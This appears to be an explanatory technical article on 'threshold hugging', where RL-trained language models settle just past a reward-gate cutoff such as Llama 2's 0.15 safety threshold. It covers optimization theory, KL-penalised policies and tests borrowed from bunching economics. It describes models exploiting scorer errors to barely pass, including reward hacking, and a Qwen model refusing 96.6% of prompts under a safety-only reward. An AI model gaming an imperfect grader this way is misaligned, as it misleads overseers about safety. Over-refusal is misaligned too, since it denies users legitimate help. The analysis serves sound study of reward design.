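# Threshold hugging: why trained policies settle just past a reward cutoff

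## Reward gates and what it means to settle at a cutoff

In AI training, a reward gate is a rule that grants or stops a reward when a score crosses a fixed value, called the cutoff. Developers use gates when they want an output to be good enough on some measure, such as safety or brevity, and care less about improvement beyond that point. Threshold hugging occurs when a trained system's outputs cluster just on the passing side of the cutoff. For example, if answers need a safety score of 0.15 to pass, a system that hugs the threshold produces many answers at 0.16 or 0.17 and few at 0.9. This matters because the score usually comes from another learned model, which makes mistakes, and when an output barely passes, even a small scoring error can mean that it should have failed.

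### Training a language model by reward

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, explains that multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability is called a policy. A policy can give different answers to the same question, so it has a spread of scores.

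People cannot grade every response that training produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to grade as people would. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) stresses that this score is only a proxy for what people want.

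Training by reward is a loop that runs hundreds or thousands of times. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximize the average reward over the prompts and the policy's random draws, so anything that raises the score becomes more likely, whether or not a person would approve of it.

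The policy starts as a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. Developers keep an unchanged copy of this starting model, called the reference model, for comparison.

The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward for differing from the reference model. For each response, it subtracts a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the policy's responses. With β at 0.01, a response that training has made ten times more likely loses about 0.023 units of reward. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used that value for the smaller models in *LLAMA 2*, Meta's account of its open chat models, and 0.005 for the larger ones. They found that the penalty steadied training and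 reduced reward hacking, in which outputs score well with the reward model and badly with people.

### Unlocking gates and stopping gates

An unlocking gate releases a reward once a score crosses the cutoff. For example, a salesperson might earn commission only if their average customer rating is at least 4 out of 5, however much they sell. *SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) uses this kind of gate in its reward. Its policy chooses among eleven ways to revise the standing instructions of a fixed language model, which writes the responses. The reward is the product of a response's quality score and safety score, each raised to a power, but it is zero if any critical safety score, such as the one for toxicity, falls below a threshold (0.8 in the paper's example).

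Under a stopping gate, improvement beyond the cutoff earns no extra reward. An employer sets one by paying hourly wages for up to forty hours a week and nothing for any hours after that. For language models, the simplest case is a gate on length. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives full reward to any response up to a minimum length, then reduces the reward until it reaches zero at a maximum length, so shortening a response that is already under the minimum gains nothing. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, put a stopping gate on a learned harm score. On harmful prompts, the reward is one minus the answer's worst harm score, or a full 1 if that score is below 0.1. An answer with a harm score of 0.09 therefore gets the same reward as one with 0.001. They set the cutoff there to give the policy more freedom to explore. Lower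 harm scores are better, so an answer passes by scoring below the cutoff, whereas with a quality score it would pass by scoring above.

A gate can unlock reward at a cutoff and still reward improvement beyond it. In the reward of Orme and colleagues, the overall safety score still counts after the gate has opened. It enters at the fourth power, so a rise from 0.8 to 1.0 multiplies the reward by about 2.4. Threshold hugging is more likely where reaching the cutoff unlocks reward but going further adds none. Extra caution tends to lower something else that the reward measures, so the best policy under such a rule usually lies at the cutoff.

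Some rewards have no sharp gate. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a graded reward that is high only when a response is both helpful and safe, and zero when the content is truly unsafe. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) has a chapter on smooth gates, which phase in the secondary rewards as an answer becomes more correct. Neither design has a particular score at which outputs should pile up.

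A sharp gate also needs a cutoff that the policy can reach. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) describes a task in which a model predicts a user's preferences and earns a reward of 1 only if the prediction is similar enough to the truth. With a similarity cutoff below 0.80, almost every prediction earned the reward, so the reward hardly distinguished good predictions from bad ones. With a cutoff above 0.95, almost none did, and the policy had too few successes to learn from. The main experiments used 0.88.

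### The Llama 2 reward

The rule used to train Llama 2 in 2023 is a clear published example of a gate that switches from one reward to another. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model had difficulty scoring both well. Each model gives a score between 0 and 1. On prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses, the reward is always the safety score. On all other prompts, the reward is the safety score if that score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

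Some invented scores show how this works:

| Prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged as risky | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On ordinary prompts, a gain of 0.02 in safety that crosses the 0.15 cutoff raises the reward from 0.14 to 0.90. The answer in the last row is far safer than the one above it but gets a lower reward because it is less helpful. Crossing the cutoff can also lower the reward, as it does for an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Touvron and colleagues then stretched the combined score with a logarithmic function and rescaled it before subtracting the KL penalty. Neither the stretching nor the rescaling changes how the answers rank, so the step at 0.15 remains.

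They chose 0.15 as the cutoff for filtering unsafe responses, which gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, and the other 11% were false alarms. Of all the unsafe responses, 55% scored below 0.15, so a gate set there would have let the other 45% through.

Neither figure applies directly where the gate operates. Meta's annotators wrote the safety prompts to provoke bad behavior, whereas the cutoff matters only on ordinary prompts. Unsafe responses are presumably rarer on ordinary prompts, which tends to make a larger share of the filter's alarms false. Training also changes the policy's responses, and a filter's accuracy on one set of responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

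Touvron and colleagues do not report whether outputs gathered at 0.15. Their closest evidence is a comparison of safety scores from two versions of the model, one trained by reward with adversarial prompts and one without. The scores shifted upward, and fewer were near zero. But they made this comparison on the safety test set, which contains the kind of prompt for which the safety score is always the reward, regardless of the cutoff. An upward shift is expected on those prompts and does not show what happened on ordinary ones.

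Developers still build rewards this way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a close successor in which a learned safety judge gives a verdict instead of a numeric score. The reward is capped at −10 for responses the judge labels unsafe and at −5 for those it labels refusals. Any other response earns its helpfulness score. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses a numeric cutoff on a judge's safety score to decide which responses receive an additional training term.

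### Testing for threshold hugging

A claim of threshold hugging is about the distribution of a policy's scores, and anyone with access to the policy and the gate model (the model whose score the gate tests) can check it. They can sample many responses from both the reference model and the trained policy on a fixed set of prompts where the gate operates, score them all with the gate model, and record each response's margin, which is how far its score is above or below the cutoff. If the trained policy hugs the threshold, a larger share of its responses than of the reference model's will fall in a narrow band on the passing side of the cutoff.

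"Excess" needs a comparison, because training that simply improves scores also changes the share of outputs in the band. Suppose the reference model puts 3% of its responses between 0.15 and 0.20 and 3% between 0.20 and 0.25. If the trained policy puts 8% in each band, the distribution has shifted, but responses haven't piled up at the cutoff. If it puts 25% in the lower band and 5% in the upper, they have.

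Economists have a well-developed version of this test, since taxpayers and firms also respond to thresholds. They fit a smooth curve to the distribution away from the threshold, extend it across the threshold, and count the cases above the curve. A bump there may have an unrelated cause, and the best check is whether it moves with the threshold. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) examines a Chinese health insurance scheme that stopped reimbursing patients once their yearly spending reached a ceiling, which makes it a stopping gate. In 2011 the ceiling was 600 yuan, and patients' spending piled up at 600. In 2012 the ceiling was 800, and spending piled up at 800 and no longer at 600. Members of another scheme, with far higher ceilings, showed no pile at either figure. The equivalent for a policy would be to train it again with the cutoff at 0.25, and once more with no gate, and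 check where its outcomes pile up, if they do.

A shortage of scores just below the cutoff can be a second sign of hugging. When the payoff jumps at a threshold, which economists call a notch, people just on the worse side have a strong reason to cross it. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions, a notch leaves a hole in the distribution on that side. The Llama 2 rule contains such a jump, so a thinning of scores just under 0.15 would be evidence of hugging. The length reward described earlier has no jump at its minimum length, so the absence of a hole there would be little evidence against hugging.

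### Averages at a limit, and bad outputs that pass

Threshold hugging concerns single outputs, so it can be detected only from their distribution. An average that equals the limit is weak evidence of it. Suppose a rule asks for responses of no more than 1,000 tokens on average. A policy that always writes about 1,000 tokens has an average at the limit, but so does one that writes 500 tokens half the time and 1,500 the other half, even though none of its responses are near 1,000 tokens and half are over. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out more generally that policies with the same mean reward can differ greatly in how often they reach high rewards.

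A pile of outputs at the cutoff also doesn't show that those outputs are bad. An output's true quality is how careful human judges would rate it on whatever the gate model is meant to measure. An answer that scores 0.16 for safety may be perfectly safe, while an unsafe answer can score 0.9. The Llama 2 cutoff of 0.15 let through 45% of unsafe responses, but the recall figure doesn't show how far above the cutoff they scored. How often a gate model errs near its cutoff has to be measured separately from how many outputs gather there.

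A policy can also legitimately pass a gate and still fall short, if the gate tests only part of what people want. The Qwen team trained a version of a small model with the safety judge's verdict as its only reward. Without extended reasoning, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Those refusals were safe, so the judge correctly passed them, and they were presumably far from the boundary of what it would accept. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and an independent classifier, WildGuard, still rated 98.1% of responses safe. A second, stricter judge rated 86.5% of them safe, compared with 99.7% for the version that refused almost everything.

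## Why the best policy under a gate usually lies at the cutoff

Suppose that the possible answers to a prompt range from reckless to very cautious, and that more cautious answers are less helpful. Let s be an answer's safety score, from 0 to 1, and let its helpfulness be 1 − s². Helpfulness is then 1 at s = 0, 0.75 at s = 0.5, and 0 at s = 1. The formula is only an illustration, but it is realistic in that each equal increase in safety reduces helpfulness by more than the last. Without a gate, the best answer has s = 0. With a gate that accepts only scores of at least 0.6, the best answer has s = 0.6 and a helpfulness of 0.64. Answers with higher scores also pass, but they are less helpful.

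The same argument covers any trade-off with a single peak. Developers usually add a gate because the policy would otherwise score too low, so the peak is on the failing side of the cutoff. Helpfulness then falls steadily as the safety score rises past the cutoff. If an answer scores above the cutoff, a slightly less safe answer would still pass and would be more helpful, so the best passing score is at the cutoff itself. A real policy produces a spread of scores, and training pushes that spread toward this optimum.

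### The optimality conditions

The general problem is to maximize an objective h(x) subject to a constraint g(x) ≤ 0, where x is whatever the optimizer can change and g(x) is the amount by which x falls short of the requirement. In the example, x is the safety score s, h is 1 − s², and g is 0.6 − s. A negative g means x exceeds the requirement.

William Karush derived the standard conditions for a solution in a 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give them for a minimization. For a maximization with one constraint, there must be a number λ, called the multiplier, such that:

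1. x meets the constraint: g(x) ≤ 0.
2. The multiplier is not negative: λ ≥ 0.
3. The multiplier or the slack is zero: λ · g(x) = 0.
4. The slope of the objective equals λ times the slope of the constraint: ∇h(x) = λ∇g(x).

The equation λ · g(x) = 0, called complementary slackness, allows two cases. If the solution has slack, λ and the slope of the objective are both zero, so the solution is a peak that the optimizer could have found without the constraint. If λ is positive, g(x) is zero and the constraint binds, meaning that the solution lies exactly on it.

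In the example, the slope of helpfulness is −2s and the slope of 0.6 − s is −1, so the slope condition gives λ = 2s. If the constraint were slack, λ and therefore s would be zero, but a score of zero fails the gate. The constraint therefore binds, so s = 0.6 and λ = 1.2.

Boyd and Vandenberghe show that these conditions identify an optimum if the problem meets two requirements. It must be convex, which here means that the objective has no separate peaks and the passing region has no gaps or dents. Some point must also pass by a margin. A point is then optimal exactly when a suitable λ exists. The example meets both requirements, but training a neural network does not, because its reward is a complicated function of millions or billions of parameters. In such a problem, a point can satisfy the conditions and still be worse than a distant alternative.

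### The multiplier as a price

The multiplier measures how much the objective would gain per unit of loosening. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* use the economists' name for it, the shadow price. At a cutoff of 0.6 the multiplier is 1.2, so raising the cutoff by 0.1 should lower helpfulness by about 0.12. The optimum moves to 0.7, and helpfulness actually falls by 0.13, from 0.64 to 0.51. Lowering the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.5 raises helpfulness by 0.11. The multiplier is exact only for tiny changes. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that, when λ solves the dual problem with no gap, tightening a constraint lowers the optimal value by at least what the multiplier predicts, and loosening it raises the optimal value by at most that much.

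A steeper trade-off between helpfulness and safety at the cutoff also means the policy gains more when the gate model overrates an answer's safety. If the gate model scores some answers 0.05 too high, an answer with a true safety of 0.55 can pass the 0.6 cutoff, and its helpfulness is about 0.06 higher than that of an answer with a true safety of 0.6.

When a constraint has slack, its Lagrange multiplier is zero and a small change in the cutoff doesn't move the optimum. The optimum does move with the cutoff when the constraint binds, so retraining with a different cutoff can reveal threshold hugging.

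### When the optimum lies elsewhere

For some prompts, the most helpful answer is also safe. Suppose helpfulness is 1 − (s − 0.8)², which peaks at a safety score of 0.8. With the cutoff at 0.6, the best answer has a safety score of 0.8, so the constraint is slack and the multiplier is zero. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 changes nothing. Raising it to 0.9 makes the constraint bind, but the multiplier is only 0.2 because helpfulness falls slowly near its peak.

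The same gate can therefore constrain the policy on some prompts and have no effect on others. The Llama 2 safety cutoff of 0.15 is low, and a good answer to a cooking question presumably scores well above it. If outputs did cluster near the cutoff, they would most likely be answers to ordinary prompts where helpfulness and the safety score conflict.

A gate can also change the policy's answer without drawing it to the cutoff. Imagine a question about a dangerous chemical with three possible answers:

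| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Instructions with steps missing | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| An explanation of the hazards | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, the gate rules out the full instructions, and the best remaining answer scores 0.9. The partial instructions barely pass but aren't very useful. Helpfulness has two peaks here, so the argument that assumes a single peak fails. How often this happens depends on whether answers can trade safety for helpfulness in small steps.

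If nothing competes with the safety score, every score that passes the gate is optimal. Suppose helpfulness is the same at every safety score and a gate gives a fixed reward for any score of at least 0.6. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 then earn the same reward, so where the outputs settle depends on the starting model and the details of training. If developers use a KL penalty, it breaks such ties by favoring passing answers that the reference model is already likely to produce.

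### Jumps and bends in the reward

In training, a gate usually changes the reward rather than forbidding anything outright, so the policy may still fail the gate if the reward for passing is too small. How large that reward must be depends on the shape of the gate.

Suppose a gate adds a fixed bonus B to helpfulness once s reaches 0.6. Below the cutoff, the best answer has s = 0 and a reward of 1. At or above it, the best answer has s = 0.6 and a reward of 0.64 + B. Crossing the cutoff therefore raises the best reward only if B is more than 0.36. The optimum is s = 0 with a bonus of 0.3 and s = 0.6 with a bonus of 0.5. It is still 0.6 with a bonus of 50, because the size of the bonus affects whether to cross the cutoff but not how far past it to go.

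A stopping gate might instead add w · min(s, 0.6), which adds w for each unit of safety up to 0.6 and nothing beyond that. Below the cutoff, the total reward is 1 − s² + ws, which rises until s reaches w/2. With w = 0.8, the optimum is therefore s = 0.4, short of the cutoff. For the optimum to reach 0.6, w must be at least 1.2, the value of the multiplier.

The bonus puts a jump in the reward at the cutoff, while the stopping gate puts a bend there. To move the optimum from 0 to 0.6, the bonus must offset the total loss in helpfulness, which is 0.36. The stopping gate must instead match the rate at which helpfulness falls just before the cutoff, where the loss is steepest. That rate is 1.2. Because the gate rewards every earlier step at the same rate, a policy at the cutoff collects 0.72 when w = 1.2, twice the bonus needed. If the bonus is slightly too small, the optimum drops to 0, but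 if w is slightly too small, the optimum falls only slightly below 0.6.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of the result for bends. They replace each limit on a policy's expected cost with a penalty proportional to any excess over the limit. The penalized problem has the same optimal solutions as the constrained one if the penalty's weight is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. The stopping gate is equivalent to a penalty of this kind, since a reward of w for each unit up to 0.6 is the same as a fixed reward of 0.6w minus w for each unit of shortfall.

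Where the optimum lies also depends on how sharply the penalty bends at the cutoff. Consider a penalty of ρ · (0.6 − s)² for scores below 0.6, which curves smoothly into the cutoff. The optimum is 0.6ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.3 for ρ = 1, 0.54 for ρ = 9 and 0.594 for ρ = 99. It approaches the cutoff as ρ grows but never reaches it, because close to the cutoff, raising the score further barely reduces the penalty but still lowers helpfulness by about 1.2 per unit of score. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training policies under safety constraints, notes that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. A policy trained with a smooth penalty may therefore settle slightly below the cutoff.

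A very large weight also causes problems. Zhang and colleagues train on samples from the previous version of the policy, and their bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to the weight. *CSPO* adds that large penalties can make updates noisier and the policy too cautious. Developers do not know the multiplier in advance, so they cannot set the weight to match it. Zhang and colleagues either raise the weight in stages or put all rewards and costs on a common scale, which let one fixed weight work well across their tasks. Other methods learn the multiplier during training.

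Some gates keep rewarding safety beyond the cutoff. This prevents hugging only if the added reward per unit of safety exceeds the multiplier, which is the rate at which more safety reduces the rest of the reward at the cutoff. Suppose the reward includes v · s at every score, in addition to a sufficient bonus. If v is 1, the optimum remains at 0.6, because further safety adds only 1 per unit and reduces the rest of the reward by at least 1.2 per unit. If v is 1.6, the optimum moves to 0.8.

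### The same gate on many prompts

Prompts in a training set have different trade-offs, so the optimal score under a single gate varies by prompt. Let helpfulness be 1 − (s − m)², where s is the answer's safety score and m is the safety score of the most helpful answer, which differs between prompts. The next table compares a bonus of 0.01 for reaching a safety score of 0.6 with a stopping gate that adds 0.2 to the reward per unit of safety up to 0.6.

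| Most helpful score, m | Optimum with the bonus | Optimum with the stopping gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both gates move every prompt with m between 0.5 and 0.6 to the cutoff, so the piles there are equally large. Below the cutoff, the bonus leaves no optimal scores between 0.5 and 0.6, because any prompt close enough for crossing to be worthwhile has crossed. The stopping gate raises the score of every prompt with m below 0.5 by 0.1, which fills the range just below the cutoff. Neither gate moves prompts with m above 0.6.

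Economists also distinguish jumps from bends, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of research on thresholds, calls them notches and kinks. Real piles are less tidy than the table. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models taxpayers who can choose only from a scattered set of incomes near the one they want. In that model, a kink produces a pile that spreads to both sides of the threshold, while a notch produces an excess on the favorable side and leaves the other side thinned but not empty.

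A model fitted to South African tax records estimates that, at the middle of three thresholds for small businesses, the incomes open to a firm were on average 9,500 rand apart if it paid a tax practitioner and 28,600 rand apart if it did not. Firms with more precise control over their reported income clustered more tightly near the threshold. If policies resemble firms in this respect, hugging should be tightest where a policy can make fine adjustments to its score.

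### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

Some training methods make the cutoff part of the definition of a good policy. In thresholded lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold. A comparison of two policies starts with the most important objective and counts each policy's value only up to the threshold. The policy with the higher counted value wins, and if they tie, the comparison moves to the next objective. The last objective counts in full, so more of it is always better.

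A policy with value u on an objective with threshold τ gets credit for min(u, τ). Suppose safety is compared first, with a threshold of 0.6, and helpfulness second. An answer with safety 0.6 and helpfulness 0.64 beats one with safety 0.9 and helpfulness 0.19, because both get 0.6 for safety and the first is more helpful. It also beats an answer with safety 0.59 and helpfulness 0.65, which loses on safety. The best answer in the running example is again the one at the cutoff. This result doesn't depend on a large enough bonus or weight, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a shortfall in safety.

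The threshold causes the hugging. In *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, Hüyük and Tekin (2019) study the lexicographic rule without thresholds, in which even a tiny gain in the first objective outweighs any gain in the others. Under that rule, the best choice in the example would be s = 1 with a useless answer.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) traces thresholded lexicographic ordering to earlier work on optimization by Waltz, which Gábor and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning. The ordering suits requirements such as arriving within 30 minutes, an example from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024). If comfort comes second and a slower ride is more comfortable, the best trip takes the full 30 minutes. When no policy can meet the threshold, a constrained problem has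 no solution, but the ordering still selects the policies that come closest on the most important objective.

Tercan and Prabhu designed an algorithm that improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold and then improves the next one, choosing directions that should not lower the first. They tested it on a small optimization problem with two objectives and a threshold of −0.5 on the first. The cautious version of the algorithm finished with the first objective at −0.450 and the second at −0.580. A variant that could give up any surplus beyond a buffer of 0.01 finished at −0.496 and −0.554. Reducing the first objective's margin from 0.050 to 0.004 therefore improved the second, as the theory predicts. The variant zigzagged to that result because it repeatedly lowered the first objective too far and then had to raise it again. The problem had two variables and no policy, so it illustrates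 the mechanism but is not evidence about how large models behave.

Training actual policies this way is harder. Earlier methods used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation, and applied the threshold to those estimates. Tercan and Prabhu show how this fails in a maze where the first objective is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Later rewards usually count for less. If the threshold equals the full exit reward, only the final step into the exit meets it, so everywhere else the agent heads for the exit and ignores the tiles. If later rewards count in full, every action meets the threshold because the agent can still reach the exit afterward, and it may never leave.

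Their own algorithm adjusts the policy directly and avoids this problem, but not reliably. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate over 100 episodes. In a maze where reaching the exit came first and avoiding bad tiles second, 4 of 10 did. These success rates do not measure how far the policies went past their thresholds.

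Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold with a slack. Their driving agent accepts every action whose estimated value is within the slack of the best, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Small losses can add up over a trip, and their guarantee limits the total loss on an objective to the slack divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total loss can approach 1, a hundred times the loss allowed at any one step.

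## How the pile of outputs forms during training

With a KL penalty, it's possible to calculate the ideal distribution of a policy's outputs exactly. In that distribution, outputs can pile up at a cutoff even when higher scores have no downside.

### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y under the policy, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and r(y) its reward. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average, over the policy's responses, of

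r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Lambert derives the policy that does this best:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*, and Z doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

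Small differences in reward therefore become large differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one earns 2.3β more reward, the ideal policy produces it ten times as often.

Suppose a gate adds a bonus B to the reward of every passing response and nothing to the others. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is then exp(B/β) for all passing responses and 1 for all failing ones, so the passing responses keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that weakening the penalty doesn't change those odds either. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with its failing responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1, which Dymetman (2026) calls the filtered model in *Binary Rewards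 and Reinforcement Learning*.

### A pile from rarity

Suppose the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cutoff is 2. About 2.3% of its outputs pass. Scores near 2 are three times as common as scores near 2.5 and twelve times as common as scores near 3. Because the gate gives no extra reward for higher scores, training preserves these ratios among passing outputs. The trained policy's passing outputs therefore have a mean score of 2.37, and 73% of them lie within 0.5 of the cutoff.

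The pile forms gradually. At first, about two responses in a batch of 100 pass, and those two probably score only a little above 2. A batch in which every response fails gives the policy no training signal about the gate. When some pass, the algorithm makes these and similar responses more likely, so later batches contain more outputs that barely pass. Once nearly all outputs pass, the gate puts little further pressure on the scores.

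Rarity does not have this effect when the cutoff is low. With a cutoff of −2, about 98% of the reference model's outputs already pass, and only 4.5% of those are within 0.5 of the cutoff. Developers can estimate the size of the effect before training against a gate by scoring a sample of the reference model's outputs.

### A tighter pile from a trade-off

The outputs concentrate further when a higher score reduces some other reward, such as helpfulness. If each additional unit of score reduces that reward by 2β, the ideal policy multiplies an output's probability by exp(−2), or about 0.14, per unit. The next table shows this effect with the same bell curve and cutoff of 2.

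| Cost per unit of score | Mean score of passing outputs | Passing outputs within 0.5 of the cutoff | Bonus needed for half of all outputs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 73% | 3.8β |
| 2β | 2.23 | 89% | 10.4β |
| 10β | 2.08 | 99.8% | 75β |

The last column rises steeply because the trade-off also pulls outputs toward low scores, and the bonus has to overcome that pull. A bonus that is large enough without a trade-off may leave almost all outputs failing the gate when there is a trade-off.

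Comparing the ratio of outputs in neighboring score bands before and after training helps distinguish rarity from trade-offs. In the reference model, the band from 2 to 2.5 holds 3.4 times as many outputs as the band from 2.5 to 3. A gate alone keeps that ratio at 3.4, however large the bonus, while a penalty of 2β per unit of score raises it to 9.1. If training leaves the ratio between neighboring passing bands unchanged, the pile probably comes from rarity. If the lower band grows relative to the upper one, something is penalizing higher scores.

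### Outputs that still fail

Even the ideal policy fails sometimes, because the KL penalty penalizes eliminating responses that the reference model often gives. A bonus of B multiplies the odds of passing by exp(B/β). In the bell-curve example without a trade-off, a bonus of 5β multiplies the odds by 148, from about 0.023 to 3.5, so about 78% of outputs pass and 22% fail. The band from 2 to 2.5 holds 56% of all outputs, up from 1.7% in the reference model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shortfall of this kind remains under a full KL penalty of any strength if the reference model sometimes fails.

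Dymetman suggests choosing the pass rate first and working back to β. For a bonus of 1 and a target of 90%, β should be 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Developers often use far weaker penalties. The smaller Llama 2 models were trained with a β of 0.01. At that value, a bonus of 1 equals 100β, and the ideal policy in the bell-curve example would almost never fail. Any remaining failures would come from incomplete training, not the penalty.

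Experiments with a strong penalty fit the theory reasonably well. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports training a small language model with β at 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the diversity of its correct answers stayed close to the starting model's, at 0.93 against 0.91. But on a mathematical task, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts was only 21%, compared with 82% for a method that replays stored correct answers instead of using a KL penalty. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the ideal policy at a β of 0.3 has only 28 times the starting model's odds of success, so it would solve 22% of the time a problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time.

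### How closely real training follows the formula

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, and a pile from rarity may form without it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, in a simplified setting with only a reward for success, the usual algorithm converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy is flexible enough, this is again the filtered model. The policy stays close to the starting model because the algorithm reweights the policy's own samples instead of pulling it toward a distant target. In their experiments on science questions, models trained this way stayed closer to the starting model than models trained on fixed examples to the same level of performance.

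The proof assumes conditions that real training doesn't meet. Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly, with 27 possible sequences of three tokens. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine sequences. The policy's choice of last token depended only on the middle one, so it couldn't reproduce the filtered model. It put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token when β was 0.2, and 97% on just one sequence when β was 0.1. A more flexible policy that could have matched the filtered model also collapsed when the penalty was weak.

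Researchers disagree somewhat about what pushes policies to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the KL-penalized objective itself often has a narrow optimum, so a policy can lose its variety even when training works perfectly.

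Whether outputs still pile up just past the cutoff depends on which responses survive. Suppose the policy settles on one response per prompt, and each is a typical passing response from the reference model. In the bell-curve example, about 73% of the survivors would then lie within 0.5 of the cutoff, so the pile would still appear across many prompts. But in Dymetman's example, the survivors were the sequences that the policy could most easily represent, and these may not score near the cutoff. The formula therefore predicts where outputs start to gather better than it predicts where a heavily trained policy ends up.

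### Why outputs settle just past the cutoff

The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of every response separately. A real policy has less control over its scores. Suppose instead that training can only move the average score (the aim), while individual scores scatter around it in a bell curve. If the aim is exactly at the cutoff, half the outputs fail. It is better to aim slightly higher, much as someone whose trip to the station varies in length leaves a few minutes early.

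The best aim balances the extra chance of passing against the cost of a higher score. If the aim is a distance a past the cutoff and the scatter has standard deviation σ, the expected reward is, up to a constant,

B · Φ(a/σ) − c · a,

where B is the bonus, c is the cost per unit of score, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best a is the point past the cutoff where the chance of passing, multiplied by the bonus, rises at exactly the rate c.

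Suppose passing the cutoff earns a bonus of 1, and helpfulness falls by 1.2 per unit past it, which is the rate at the cutoff of 0.6 in the running example. With a scatter of 0.05, the best aim is about 0.10 past the cutoff, and 2.6% of outputs fail. Reducing the scatter to 0.01 moves the best aim to about 0.03 past the cutoff and lowers the failure rate to 0.4%. A policy that becomes more consistent during training can therefore move closer to the cutoff and still fail less often.

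The size of the bonus now slightly affects how far past the cutoff the outputs settle, whereas it had no effect when the policy could hit a score exactly. With a scatter of 0.05, raising the bonus from 1 to 10 moves the best aim only from 0.10 to 0.14 past the cutoff.

Stopping gates are different because an output slightly below the cutoff loses only a little reward. Suppose the gate adds w per unit of score up to the cutoff, and the penalty for aiming higher is still 1.2 per unit. Raising the aim increases the gate's reward only for outputs below the cutoff, so the best aim leaves a fraction 1.2/w of outputs below it. If w is 2.4, half the outputs fall short and the best aim is the cutoff itself. If w is 12, one output in ten falls short. A pile under a stopping gate can therefore straddle the cutoff, whereas a large bonus keeps most of the pile on the passing side.

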